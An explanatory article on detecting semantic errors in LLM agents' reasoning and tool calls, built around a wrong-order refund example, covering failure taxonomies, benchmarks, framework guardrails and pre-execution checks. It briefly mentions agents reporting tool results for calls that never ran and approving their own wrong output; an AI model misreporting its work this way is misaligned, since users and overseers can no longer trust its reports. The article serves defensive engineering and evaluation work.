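# Detecting semantic errors in the reasoning and tool use of LLM agents

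## What a semantic error is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. It writes text, requests tools such as a database search or a payment service, reads the results, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Developers use agents to search the web, diagnose server faults and deal with customers. An agent that deals with customers may move real money.

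A semantic error is a well-formed step that is wrong for the task. The agent may pick the wrong tool, fill in the wrong value, misread a result or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A structural error is a mistake of form, such as a request that leaves out a required field or names a tool that does not exist. Ordinary software can reject structural errors without knowing what the task was. Semantic errors usually do not cause a crash, and they are hard to detect because a step's correctness depends on what the user wanted and what is true. Software that checks only form does not have that information.

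The term "semantic error" covers honest mistakes. It excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's planted instructions or deliberately deceives its users, which raise different problems and need different defences.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It parses the model's requests, runs the tools and returns the results. The developer guides *How tool use works* (Anthropic) and *Function calling* (OpenAI) describe nearly the same loop.

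1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a formal description of its arguments: their names, types and permitted forms.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments.
3. The harness parses the request and runs the tool's code.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
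5. The model answers, or requests another tool, in which case the loop returns to step 3.

One execution of this loop on one task is a run, and the record of its steps is a trace.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call in a trace therefore proves only that the model generated a request. Requesting a tool, executing the request and using the result correctly are separate steps, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

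The parser is the weak point between the model's request and the tool's execution. Grace Ableidinger and Sawyer Bowerman of the software company Red Hat describe a parser that expects the label "arguments" where the model has written "parameters". It can pass on an empty set of values, so that the tool runs on the wrong input. Another parser, built for one call per reply, keeps the first of three calls and drops the rest. Nothing crashes in either case, and the agent continues as if every step had worked.

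After a tool call runs, the weak point is how the model uses the output. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, has three failure labels for tasks that need a tool: the model never produced a valid executed call, it made the call but did not use the returned data, or it made the call but added invented data to the answer. A score based only on final success would not distinguish these failures. Fabricated tool use means reporting a tool's result or action when no such call ran.

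### A refund to the wrong order

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for a $40 refund on order A-17, and the agent calls `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)`. The call satisfies the schema, which requires a positive amount and an order number made of a letter, a hyphen and two digits.

Suppose also that A-71 is a real order that someone else placed for more than 40 dollars. The payment service finds the order, sends the money and returns a success message, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. All the software has worked as intended. This is a silent failure, an error that takes effect without any signal that something went wrong. *RITE* (2026), a study of e-commerce agents, applies the same criterion to tool outputs, counting an output as a silent error if it is wrong but fits the schema and raises no exception.

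The same call would have been right if the customer had asked about order A-71, so checking the call alone can't reveal the error, however strict the schema. A detector (anything that flags a step or run as wrong, from a simple rule to another model) has to compare the call with something else, such as the customer's message or the shop's record of who placed which order.

Semantic errors and silent failures overlap but are not the same. If order A-71 did not exist, the payment service would report that it could not find the order, so the semantic error would not be silent. Red Hat's parser failures are silent but are not semantic errors, because they begin with a mismatch of form.

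### Four kinds of semantic error

Variants of the refund show the main kinds, each beside a structural error at the same point in the run.

| Kind | Semantic error | Structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `store_credit(order_id="A-17", amount=40)`, when the customer asked for money | `refund_order(...)`, when no tool has that name |
| Wrong argument | `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)` | `refund(order_id="A-17")`, with no amount |
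| Misread or wrongly trusted result | The tool returns "pending review" and the agent reports the refund as paid | The tool returns text that the harness cannot parse |
| Faulty inference | The shop allows refunds for 30 days, the order arrived 17 days ago, and the agent concludes that the period is over | The model's reply breaks off or comes back empty |

Choosing the wrong tool includes calling a tool when no call is needed. For example, a second `refund` call identical to a correct first one is well formed, but it is an error because the customer has already received the money. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, lists the seven error types in an earlier taxonomy called ToolScan. Four are errors of form (wrong argument names, wrong argument types, nonexistent functions and invalid formatting), and three are semantic (wrong argument values, repeated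 calls and missing calls).

When a request is spoken, a model can call a tool with a wrong argument because it misheard a value, such as "seventeen" for "seventy-one". In *From Text to Voice* (2026), incorrect, incomplete or misheard values made up 39.5% of the failures of Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes speech as input. Missing or invalid arguments made up 14.6%.

An agent can misread a tool's result or wrongly trust it, and the two errors need different checks. In the "pending review" case, the tool returned correct information and the agent misread it. Suppose instead that the order lookup returns an old copy of the record, which shows A-17 as already refunded. The agent reads it correctly and turns the customer away. The customer is out 40 dollars whether or not the agent is to blame. The agent's blame depends on whether it had grounds for doubt, for instance because the customer had just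 written that no money had come.

Faulty inference has the weakest structural counterpart because reasoning in prose has no schema to check against. Software can detect an empty reply, but it cannot determine from the form of a sentence whether 17 days fall within a 30-day period.

The kinds of semantic error also overlap. If a lookup returned both A-17 and A-71 and the agent copied the wrong line, it first misread a result and then passed a wrong argument. In practice, careful people label such runs differently.

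### How failures divide in real traces

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy called MAST by reading traces first and then devising categories. The initial analysis covered more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, for instance as planner, programmer and tester. It took each annotator over 20 hours.

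Three annotators then independently labelled the same five traces using the draft definitions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was very weak at 0.24. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions over further rounds until it reached 0.88. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1 prompted to assess a trace, later reached 0.77 against the experts. Even people experienced with these systems could not agree on what had gone wrong until they had negotiated what the terms meant, and the errors that any semantic error detector looks for are defined through this kind of negotiation.

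The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. In more than 200 traces from systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, 42% of the labelled failures were specification issues, such as disobeying the task's instructions or repeating finished steps. Another 37% were misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or acting against the agent's own stated reasoning. The remaining 21% were verification failures, in which the system stopped too early, checked too little, or checked incorrectly. The most common single mode was step repetition, at 17%.

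None of MAST's 14 modes is a malformed call, which fits the view that form is not the main problem, but none is a wrong tool or a wrong argument either. The A-71 refund would presumably count as a mismatch between reasoning and action if the agent had written "A-17" just before the call, and as disobeying the task's instructions if it had not. MAST describes how teams of agents fail and is too coarse to classify individual tool calls. Some of its modes also depend on the setting, since *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of them, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent has its own private context.

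The taxonomy has worked better as a way to compare newer models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a December post with IBM Research, applied it to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Traces from Gemini 3 Flash showed an average of 2.6 failure modes, and those from GPT-OSS-120B 5.3. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the mode that best separated failed from successful traces was incorrect verification, where the agent approves its own wrong output. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that gap probably follows from the definition, since an agent that approves a wrong answer has both verified incorrectly and failed the task. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%, so half of that model's successful runs succeeded despite an incorrect verification.

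*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of errors in individual calls. Deep search agents search the web for a specific fact, and deep research agents write long reports from many sources. The paper separates system-level errors, which arise in calling tools and reaching web pages, from task-level errors in strategy and reasoning. For the system-level errors, a parser extracted each tool call and the reasoning before it, and GPT-5 judged whether the two matched. The traces came from MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, on 403 search tasks from four benchmarks.

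GPT-5 found an error in 7,242 of 19,574 steps, or 37%. Most of these errors did not involve broken syntax or failed connections, despite the label "system-level". The breakdown below sorts them by whether a check on the call's form could have rejected it.

| What went wrong | Steps | Share of error steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed call with an unsuitable tool or an irrelevant query | 4,884 | 67% |
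| Page blocked, missing or in an unreadable medium | 1,256 | 17% |
| Malformed call, nonexistent tool, or missing or invalid arguments | 767 | 11% |
| Garbled search string, or unclassified | 335 | 5% |

The top row consists mainly of 2,597 calls that used a tool for the wrong job, such as pasting a web address into a text search, and 2,030 that used the wrong specialised tool, such as looking up a preprint's identifier on Wikipedia. Both are wrong-tool semantic errors. The counts depend on GPT-5's judgment and cover only one model, so the exact shares will not carry over to other agents.

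Faulty steps also did not predict failed tasks. On the GAIA benchmark, only 28% of steps were free of system-level errors, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 75% of steps were free of them, but the agent answered only 17% of the questions correctly. BrowseComp's questions are harder, and an agent can recover from some errors, such as pasting an address into the wrong box, by trying again.

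GPT-5 also labelled whole runs for task-level errors. The agent built on GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 174 of 403 runs, compared with 18 for MiroThinker-30B, whose most common error was poor search queries. On the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini gave 41 correct answers, but GPT-5 found only 19 of its runs free of task-level errors, so at least 22 correct answers came from runs it had labelled as faulty. The study also covered two deep research systems. The one running on GPT-5 drifted from its instructions in 51 of 100 reports, and the one running on Step-3.5-Flash made claims that its sources didn't support in 80.

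Form is also the smaller problem in other tests. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the errors of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on tasks modelled on real user behaviour. Arguments of the wrong type made up between 1% and 3.5% of each model's errors, and wrong values between 6.5% and 15%. A category that combines wrong tools with missing information ranged from 8% to 31%. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.0 calls in the wrong format at every level of difficulty. Some structural errors remained, and at the hardest level GPT-5.4 left out a required argument about once per task. A schema check always catches a missing required argument, but it would have accepted the A-71 refund.

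### Detection, localisation and repair

Detecting an error means establishing that a run or a step is wrong. Localising it means identifying the step where the run went wrong, and repairing it means correcting the result. A shop might detect the bad refund when the customer complains. To localise the error, someone has to read back through the trace, perhaps to an earlier lookup that listed both orders, and studies differ on which step they count as the source of the error. Repair means paying the first customer and trying to recover 40 dollars from the second, which may not be possible. Being good at one of these tasks does not imply being good at the others. The runs in the deep search study averaged 49 steps, so someone who knows only that a run contains an error still has a lot to read to find it.

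Three measures describe how well a detector does the first job. Suppose the shop reviews ten finished runs by hand and finds a semantic error in four of them. Its detector had flagged five of the ten runs, three of them faulty and two correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the detector flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.

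Recall means little by itself, since a detector that flags every run has perfect recall. Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same detector checks 1,000 runs of which 40 are faulty, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 30 of the faulty runs and 320 of the correct ones. Its precision falls from 60% to about 9%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors therefore overstates the detector's precision on an agent that is usually right.

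A false-alarm rate can also be the share of correct steps that the detector flags, which can be much lower than the share of correct runs it interrupts. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and its false alarms are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of error-free runs that are 49 steps long.

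## What agent frameworks check by default

An agent framework is a library that supplies the harness, so a developer only has to write the tools and instructions. A common complaint is that frameworks help developers compose workflows but do not detect wrong reasoning or wrong calls. The documentation of five frameworks largely supports this complaint for agents with default settings. The framework checks the form of a call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. It also lets developers attach further checks, which they usually have to write themselves.

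The five frameworks, with sources in parentheses, are LangChain's LangGraph (*Guardrails* and *ToolNode*); Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen (*Agent Middleware*); OpenAI's Agents SDK (*Guardrails and human review*); Google's Agent Development Kit, or ADK (*Design Patterns and Best Practices for Callbacks*); and CrewAI (*Tool Call Hooks*). The table also includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools that run on separate servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that its main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

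| Framework or standard | Ready-made | Left to the developer's own code |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph | Argument validation, saved state, approval for chosen tools, detection of personal data such as card numbers | Middleware around the agent, the model and each tool call |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Argument validation, saved state for workflows, approval for chosen tools | Middleware that can inspect, change or stop a call |
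| OpenAI Agents SDK | Argument schemas, approval for chosen tools, saved state for paused runs | Guardrails on the user's input, the final output and the developer's own tools |
| Google ADK | Session state, content filters on Gemini models | Callbacks and plugins before and after model and tool calls |
| CrewAI | Up to three retries when a task's output fails a guardrail | Guardrails on task output, hooks before and after tool calls |
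| MCP | Input and output schemas, a standard way to report tool errors | Approval, timeouts and logging, which the standard recommends |

Much of what agent frameworks provide by default keeps a run going when something fails or has to wait. A retry helps if a server was briefly down. A timeout stops the agent from waiting forever, but it does not show whether a payment went through before the reply was lost. Saved state lets a paused run resume. The article series *Microsoft Agent Framework* describes how its workflows run in discrete steps, which allows them to pause cleanly. If the agent picked the wrong order number before the pause, the saved state contains that wrong number.

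### What schema validation covers

By default, when the model supplies invalid arguments, LangGraph catches the error and sends the model a description of it so that the model can try again. It doesn't do this for errors inside the tool, which LangChain raises again, ending the run unless the developer has written code to handle them.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has an input schema and may also have an output schema. Servers must validate all inputs, and their structured results must match the output schema if there is one. The software on the agent's side should also check the results, but doesn't have to.

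The protocol also reports failures in two ways. A request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the model may never see. A value out of range or a broken business rule produces a tool error, which the agent's software should show to the model so that it can correct itself. Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* established this treatment of invalid values.

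That Model Context Protocol proposal gives the example of a travel tool that takes a departure date. A schema can require the form dd/mm/yyyy but can't require the date to be in the future, so the tool's own code has to compare it with today's date. A schema also can't check whether an order number belongs to a particular customer, because it has no access to the record of who placed the order.

A tool's own code can catch some semantic errors, as Model Context Protocol's *Errors* shows with a tool that reads notes. A request for the note "drafts", which does not exist, satisfies the schema because any string would. The developer's code fails to find the note and returns an error that lists the only available identifier, "welcome". The model then retries with "welcome" and succeeds, but no part of the software has checked that the user wanted that note. In the shop, an error message that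 listed valid order numbers could lead an agent to replace an order number that doesn't exist with one that belongs to somebody else, and the tool would not report the second mistake.

Permissions offer more protection here than schemas. The Model Context Protocol's guidance gives the example of a shopping basket whose identifier the model has to pass from one call to the next. The protocol treats that identifier as an ordinary string, so the guidance advises servers to check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket. Similarly, a shop that ran its refund tool with the customer's permissions would block the refund on A-71, but it would still allow a refund on the wrong order if that order belonged to the customer.

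### Hooks and guardrails

A hook is a point in the loop where the framework runs the developer's code. In Google's ADK, a function called `before_tool_callback` can inspect a tool's arguments and block the call by returning a prepared response. Microsoft's function middleware receives the arguments after they have passed validation and can stop or change the call. This is the right moment to catch the A-71 refund, because the money has not moved and the wrong number is visible in the arguments, but the call will still go through unless the developer has written a check for that error.

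Most of the sample checks in the documentation search for content that is unwanted whatever the user's request, so one rule can serve every conversation. LangChain's example blocks requests that contain "hack", "exploit" or "malware", and Microsoft's blocks those that mention a password or a secret. OpenAI's examples look for maths homework and for text that resembles a secret key. Checking the refund requires comparing the call with the request behind it. Google comes closer when it suggests checking a call's parameters against the agent's state or an outside policy, but the developer has to decide what the state should hold and write the policy.

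LangChain also divides guardrails into deterministic and model-based checks. A deterministic check is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input, such as a keyword search. It is fast and cheap but can miss subtle violations. A model-based check calls a model, which can catch more of these violations but is slower and costs more. Either type can run in the same hook.

Where the developer puts a guardrail matters as much as what it does. In OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. If an agent refunds the wrong person, an input guardrail would check the customer's message, which is a valid request, and an output guardrail would check the agent's reply after the shop has already paid. A tool guardrail would check the refund call before the payment is made.

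According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails cover function tools that the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files. Input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time, so a tool may already have acted by the time a guardrail flags the input. OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

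### Human approval

Human approval is the only built-in feature of these frameworks that could plausibly catch the A-71 refund without new detection code. The developer marks a tool as sensitive, the run pauses before calling it, and a person accepts or rejects the proposed call. LangChain describes this as one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions, and MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

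Microsoft Agent Framework runs requested tool calls automatically unless developers turn on human approval, according to Dev Leader's programming guide *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). The sample code in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* turns approval off for one tool, with a comment that this is for brevity and that developers should require approval in production.

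The reviewer also needs enough information to spot an error. Microsoft's approval request contains the function's name and arguments, so an employee of the shop would see `refund(order_id="A-71", amount=40)` and have no reason to object. The employee could spot the error if the screen also showed the customer's message, and the customer might spot it without that help. OpenAI's sample program prints only the tool's name and then approves the call. This is fine for a demonstration, but if a developer copied the pattern, people would approve refunds without seeing the order number.

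### The refund in a default setup

Suppose a developer gives an agent the refund tool and its schema, turns on tracing, and adds no guardrails, approval or special permissions. The customer asks for a refund on A-17. The next table shows what happens to three wrong calls in this setup.

| Order number in the call | Schema check | Payment service | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A71`, with no hyphen | Fails | Never gets the call | A validation error, and a chance to retry |
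| `A-99`, which does not exist | Passes | Finds no such order | A tool error, and a chance to retry |
| `A-71`, another customer's order | Passes | Pays $40 | A success message |

An output schema would not change the last row. Even if the schema required the payment service to return a status and a payment number, the service would return both correctly for the payment it made.

The trace determines what the developer can find out afterwards. Many tracing products use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. LLM Agents Survey's *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* describes an extension for generative AI, still under development, that standardises the names of the details attached to each span, such as the model requested and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments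 that models process). A further specification covers agent operations. Common names let a developer compare traces from different frameworks in the same viewer.

With one span per step, the trace of the A-71 refund would look roughly like this (the times and token counts are invented):

```
agent run               3.1 s   no error
  model call            1.4 s   no error   812 tokens in, 31 out
  tool call: refund     0.6 s   no error
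  model call            1.1 s   no error   858 tokens in, 24 out
```

A correct refund on A-17 would leave the same trace. A span's status shows whether the operation finished, and here every operation did. The trace omits the conversation because the OpenTelemetry conventions recommend leaving out prompts and model outputs by default, for privacy and cost. The customer's "A-17" was in a prompt and the agent's "A-71" was in a model output, so an engineer with only this trace could not find the mistake even after the customer complained.

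If developers choose to record the content, the trace contains both order numbers, and a reader can see that they differ. Tracing products make this easier. For example, LangSmith, LangChain's own tool, displays each model call and tool call of a LangGraph run as a tree. But a person or program still has to compare the numbers and know that they were supposed to match.

### Evaluators sold with tracing products

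Many tracing products include evaluators, often LLM judges, that score the recorded steps. The open-source product Arize Phoenix has judges for relevance, toxicity and response quality. HoneyHive runs its evaluators on live traffic and checks, among other things, whether an answer is faithful to its sources.

Splunk's Tool Error evaluator sends the logs and outputs of each tool call to a model, such as GPT-4o-mini, and prompts it to reason step by step about whether the tool ran without errors. The evaluator returns true if the model finds an execution error, and it adds an explanation. Galileo's *Tool Error* describes the same method in nearly the same words. Both vendors list four common failures: an outside service that is down, invalid parameters, a timeout, and missing permissions.

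This kind of judge can be useful when a tool returns "permission denied" as ordinary text and sets no error flag. It should find no error in the A-71 refund, because the tool ran as intended. A dashboard with no tool errors therefore shows only that the tools worked, and an agent could send every refund to the wrong customer while the dashboard still showed no errors.

An evaluator for tool selection has the harder task of determining whether the agent should have made this call at all. Its judge needs the user's request and the list of available tools as well as the call. The judge also has to compare the arguments with the request, because `refund` was the right tool for this customer and checking only the choice of tool would miss the error. If the evaluator works from finished traces, it can report the error only after the agent has issued the refund.

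Other evaluators check the agent's text for invented facts. CrewAI's *Hallucination Guardrail*, part of its enterprise product, uses a model to score a task's output from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to a reference text, which can include tool responses. CrewAI estimates that this adds one to three seconds per task. In the refund case, the agent's statement that the refund is on its way would be faithful to a reference containing only the payment service's success message. The guardrail could catch the error only if it also had the customer's original request.

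The feature's name can also mislead users of CrewAI's free version. Glama hosts a copy of CrewAI's test code from an older version, in which the open-source guardrail accepts every output whatever its settings. The test confirms that this is intended, and the guardrail's internal description includes the term "no-op", meaning code that does nothing.

### Who should supply the judgement

Frameworks leave these checks to developers for good reason. Only the shop knows who placed which order, or whether one member of a household may claim a refund for another. A framework used by shops, hospitals and banks cannot include all their rules. Even ready-made checks for invented facts need information from the developer. The one in OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* requires a store of reference documents. A general judge on every call would also add cost and delay, and its false alarms would interrupt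 correct runs.

However, some checks need no knowledge of the shop. The framework already holds the conversation, so it could check whether a call contains an order number the customer never mentioned. This would raise a false alarm whenever the agent had properly looked the number up, for example after a request to "refund my last order", but a framework could still offer the check as an option for tools that move money.

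Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a reviewer called Auto-review. OpenAI discusses it in its security guidance, where the concern is actions outside the approved scope rather than honest mistakes. Applications built with the Agents SDK do not include Auto-review automatically. OpenAI tells developers to add review to their own harness and points to Auto-review's published policy as one approach.

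## Checking a tool call before it runs

The hook before a tool call is the last point at which a mistake is easy to correct. If the hook blocks the refund on A-71, the agent only has to try again, whereas once the payment has gone out, the shop has to ask the recipient to return the 40 dollars.

Checks at this stage range from a parser that takes a few milliseconds to a rehearsal of the whole task that takes several model calls. The table lists them roughly from least to most compute.

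| Check | What it needs | A call it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A parser | One that breaks off halfway | Any complete call |
| Schema | The tool's schema | `order_id="A71"` | Any order number in the right form |
| Existence | A lookup in the shop's records | `order_id="A-99"` | Any real order |
| Domain rules | Written rules and the data they refer to | A refund larger than the price paid | Any call that breaks no written rule |
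| Argument tracing | A record of where each value came from | An order number that nobody supplied | A wrong choice among properly sourced values |
| Review by a second model | One more model call | One that conflicts with the request | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |
| Simulated execution | Several more model calls | A plan that would leave the task unfinished | Errors that depend on real data |

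Syntax, schema and existence checks never use the customer's message, and domain rules usually don't either. They can show that a call is possible and permitted, but not that the customer asked for it.

### Syntax, schema and existence

Schema checks help small models a lot. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) splits a long list of tools into groups and has a model propose a call from each group. A rule-based validator discards any proposal with a nonexistent tool, a missing or unknown argument, or a value of the wrong type. The model then chooses again from the remaining tools. With 20 tools to choose from, the validator raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 52.2% to 64.8% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. Larger models make few of these errors, so they would probably gain less.

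Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured cheap checks on shell commands, the typed instructions with which a coding agent runs programs. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The 1,986 valid ones come from a collection of examples that volunteers maintain. Althoubi altered commands to produce four kinds of error, with 1,986 examples of each: a program that does not exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option (a word after two dashes) and an invalid short option (a letter after one dash). The verifier runs three checks:

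1. `bash -n`, the shell's own parser, reads the command without running it.
2. `which` looks for the program on the machine.
3. A comparison looks up each option in a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

| Checks used | Recall | False-alarm rate on valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |

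The 50% follows from the benchmark's design. Two of its four equally large groups contain syntax errors or commands that don't exist. Althoubi confirmed those errors with `bash -n` and `which`, so the same programs were bound to find them all. Only the option check was really tested, and it caught 91.6% of invalid options. It also produced all 198 false alarms, each on a genuine option that was missing from the extracted list.

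The verifier takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command, which is fast enough to check every one. Its precision of 97.5% depends on the benchmark, where four fifths of the commands are invalid. If an agent got 50 of every 1,000 commands wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 48 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Real errors may be rarer still. Althoubi tested 42 commands written by a Claude model and all were valid, but the sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

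### Abstaining, warning and blocking

A verifier can reduce false alarms by abstaining, that is, giving no verdict and letting the command run. Althoubi's verifier abstains when it finds no list of options for a program. A refined version also abstains on options with one dash and several letters, such as `-xf` in `tar -xf`, because `-xf` could be a single option or `-x` and `-f` together, and the help text often doesn't make clear which.

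Abstaining on these options lowered the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 7.0% and left recall at 95.8%. But recall stayed the same only because none of the errors in the benchmark had this form. On real commands, some invalid options would get through.

Althoubi then combined the checks into a gate that either blocks a command or warns the agent. It blocks commands that have a syntax error or call a missing program. If an option is doubtful, it warns the agent, which can act on the warning or still run the command. On the benchmark, the gate blocked half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones, and it warned about 7.0% of the valid ones. In practice, even the blocking checks can be wrong. `bash -n` rejects incomplete fragments, and `which` misses user-defined shortcuts, so Althoubi advises abstaining in those cases too.

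Blocking some commands and only warning about others works for commands that the agent can undo or repeat. But a warning that lets a refund proceed is little use, and a shop would do better to hold doubtful payments until a person has checked them.

### Code edits that land in the wrong place

Althoubi's other benchmark is more like the A-71 refund, because its edits can succeed in the wrong place. It has 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi first wrote the correct final version of each file, then expressed the edit in several formats and changed the original file as if someone had worked on it after the agent read it. Some changes added or removed lines above the edit, and others altered the indentation. Each trial ended in success, a clean failure that the agent would know about, or a silent failure.

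Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line at the top before the edit runs. The code it meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53, so the edit overwrites one line it should have kept and leaves one it should have replaced. The edit raises no error because lines 40 to 52 still exist.

An exact search-and-replace edit quotes the code it will replace. The search still finds that code if it has moved, but if the code has changed, the search finds nothing and the edit fails with an error.

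| Edit format | How it finds the place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line range | Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact search-and-replace | The old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace ignoring spacing | The old code | 57.1% | 0% |
| Unified diff | The old code and the lines around it | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Approximate search-and-replace | Code similar to the old code | 97.7% | 2.3% |

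Exact matching is safe but often rejects edits that it could have made. Approximate matching makes nearly all of these edits, but its silent failures rose to 39% when an edit had several separate parts. Replacing a whole function by name went wrong in 12.7% of trials even when the file had not changed, because some files had two functions with the same name.

An edit that quotes the old code can still fail silently if the quote matches more than one place. When Althoubi let exact search-and-replace use the first of several matches, 2.0% of edits failed this way. The Robust-Apply applier therefore refuses ambiguous matches. It accepts a unique exact match, or an approximate one that is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate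 matching.

An order number has the same weakness as a line number: it points to a record without describing what should be there. Althoubi advises preferring actions that software can compare with their content. A shop could require the refund call to include the item as well as the order number, and refuse the call if the two don't match. If order A-17 was for a kettle and A-71 was for a lamp, the shop would refuse `refund(order_id="A-71", item="kettle", amount=40)`. This check would not catch the error if the agent had copied both the order number and the item from the wrong line of a lookup.

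### Domain rules at the point of action

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for rules that apply while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a financial transaction can require the user's confirmation if the amount exceeds a threshold. The response can also be to have the agent re-examine what it has done. *AgentSpec* has versions for agents that run code, control robots and drive cars.

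In plain words, a rule for the shop might be:

```
when   the agent calls refund
if     the order belongs to a different customer
then   block the call
```

This rule stops the refund on A-71, but a rule requiring confirmation above $100 would not, because the refund is for $40. The rule language makes enforcement reliable, but someone still has to work out which rule is needed.

Another option is to derive the rules from an existing ontology, a formal description of what kinds of things a field contains and how they may be related. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn chemistry ontologies into tools. An agent then read 30 papers on cage-shaped molecules and recorded in a database how chemists had made the molecules. It could add to the database only through these tools,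 so every addition had to pass their checks.

In one example, a paper gave a temperature of "120 C". The agent passed the unit as "C", and the tool rejected it with a message listing the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent tried again with "degree Celsius" and succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues then switched off this feedback and measured the change in F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For the steps of each recipe, F1 fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent left out more details. For the chemicals, it fell only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.724.

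Constraints of this kind improved completeness more than accuracy. Even with the feedback, 17% of the recorded details about recipe steps did not match the human annotations. The temperature tool would also have accepted 210 degrees Celsius when the paper said 120.

Writing rules by hand takes time. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses models to write them instead. The method starts with outputs labeled correct or incorrect. A model drafts short Python checks, examines the cases they get wrong, and revises the checks over 20 rounds. The final sets contain one to six checks each.

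On ComplexFuncBench, a test of multi-step tool calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks raised F1 from 55.6 to 96.4 (out of 100) on outputs from GPT-4.1, the model whose outputs had guided the search. The same checks scored 74.3 on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's checks scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs but 49.7 on Flash-Lite's, no better than its first draft. Some of the learned rules evidently fitted patterns specific to GPT-4.1's outputs, so a developer who changes the agent's model should test such rules again.

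### Tracing each argument to its source

An ownership rule would not help if both orders belonged to the same customer. In that case, the check has to determine where "A-71" came from.

The simplest method is to search the customer's message for the order number in the call. That would block this call, but it would also block any correct refund whose order number the agent had to look up. Searching earlier tool results as well removes those false alarms but can miss errors. If the agent had looked up the customer's orders and found both A-17 and A-71, the wrong number would pass because it appears in the results.

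Better methods record how each value reached the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, recommends linking sources, arguments, tool outputs and later uses in a single chain. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph of the user's prompt and the tool calls, with arrows showing which arguments took their values from the prompt or an earlier call. The system treats a value as hostile if its stated source matches nothing in the graph.

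*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system called PACT, which attaches a tag to every value. The tag contains the value's sources *O*, a trust level *τ*, and any outstanding obligations *B*. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

```
merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩
```

When two values are combined, the result keeps the sources and obligations of both and takes the lower level of trust, so mixing a doubtful value with a reliable one cannot make the doubtful value look reliable. Before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's tag with a contract for that argument. This check needs no model call, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of arguments and the size of their tags.

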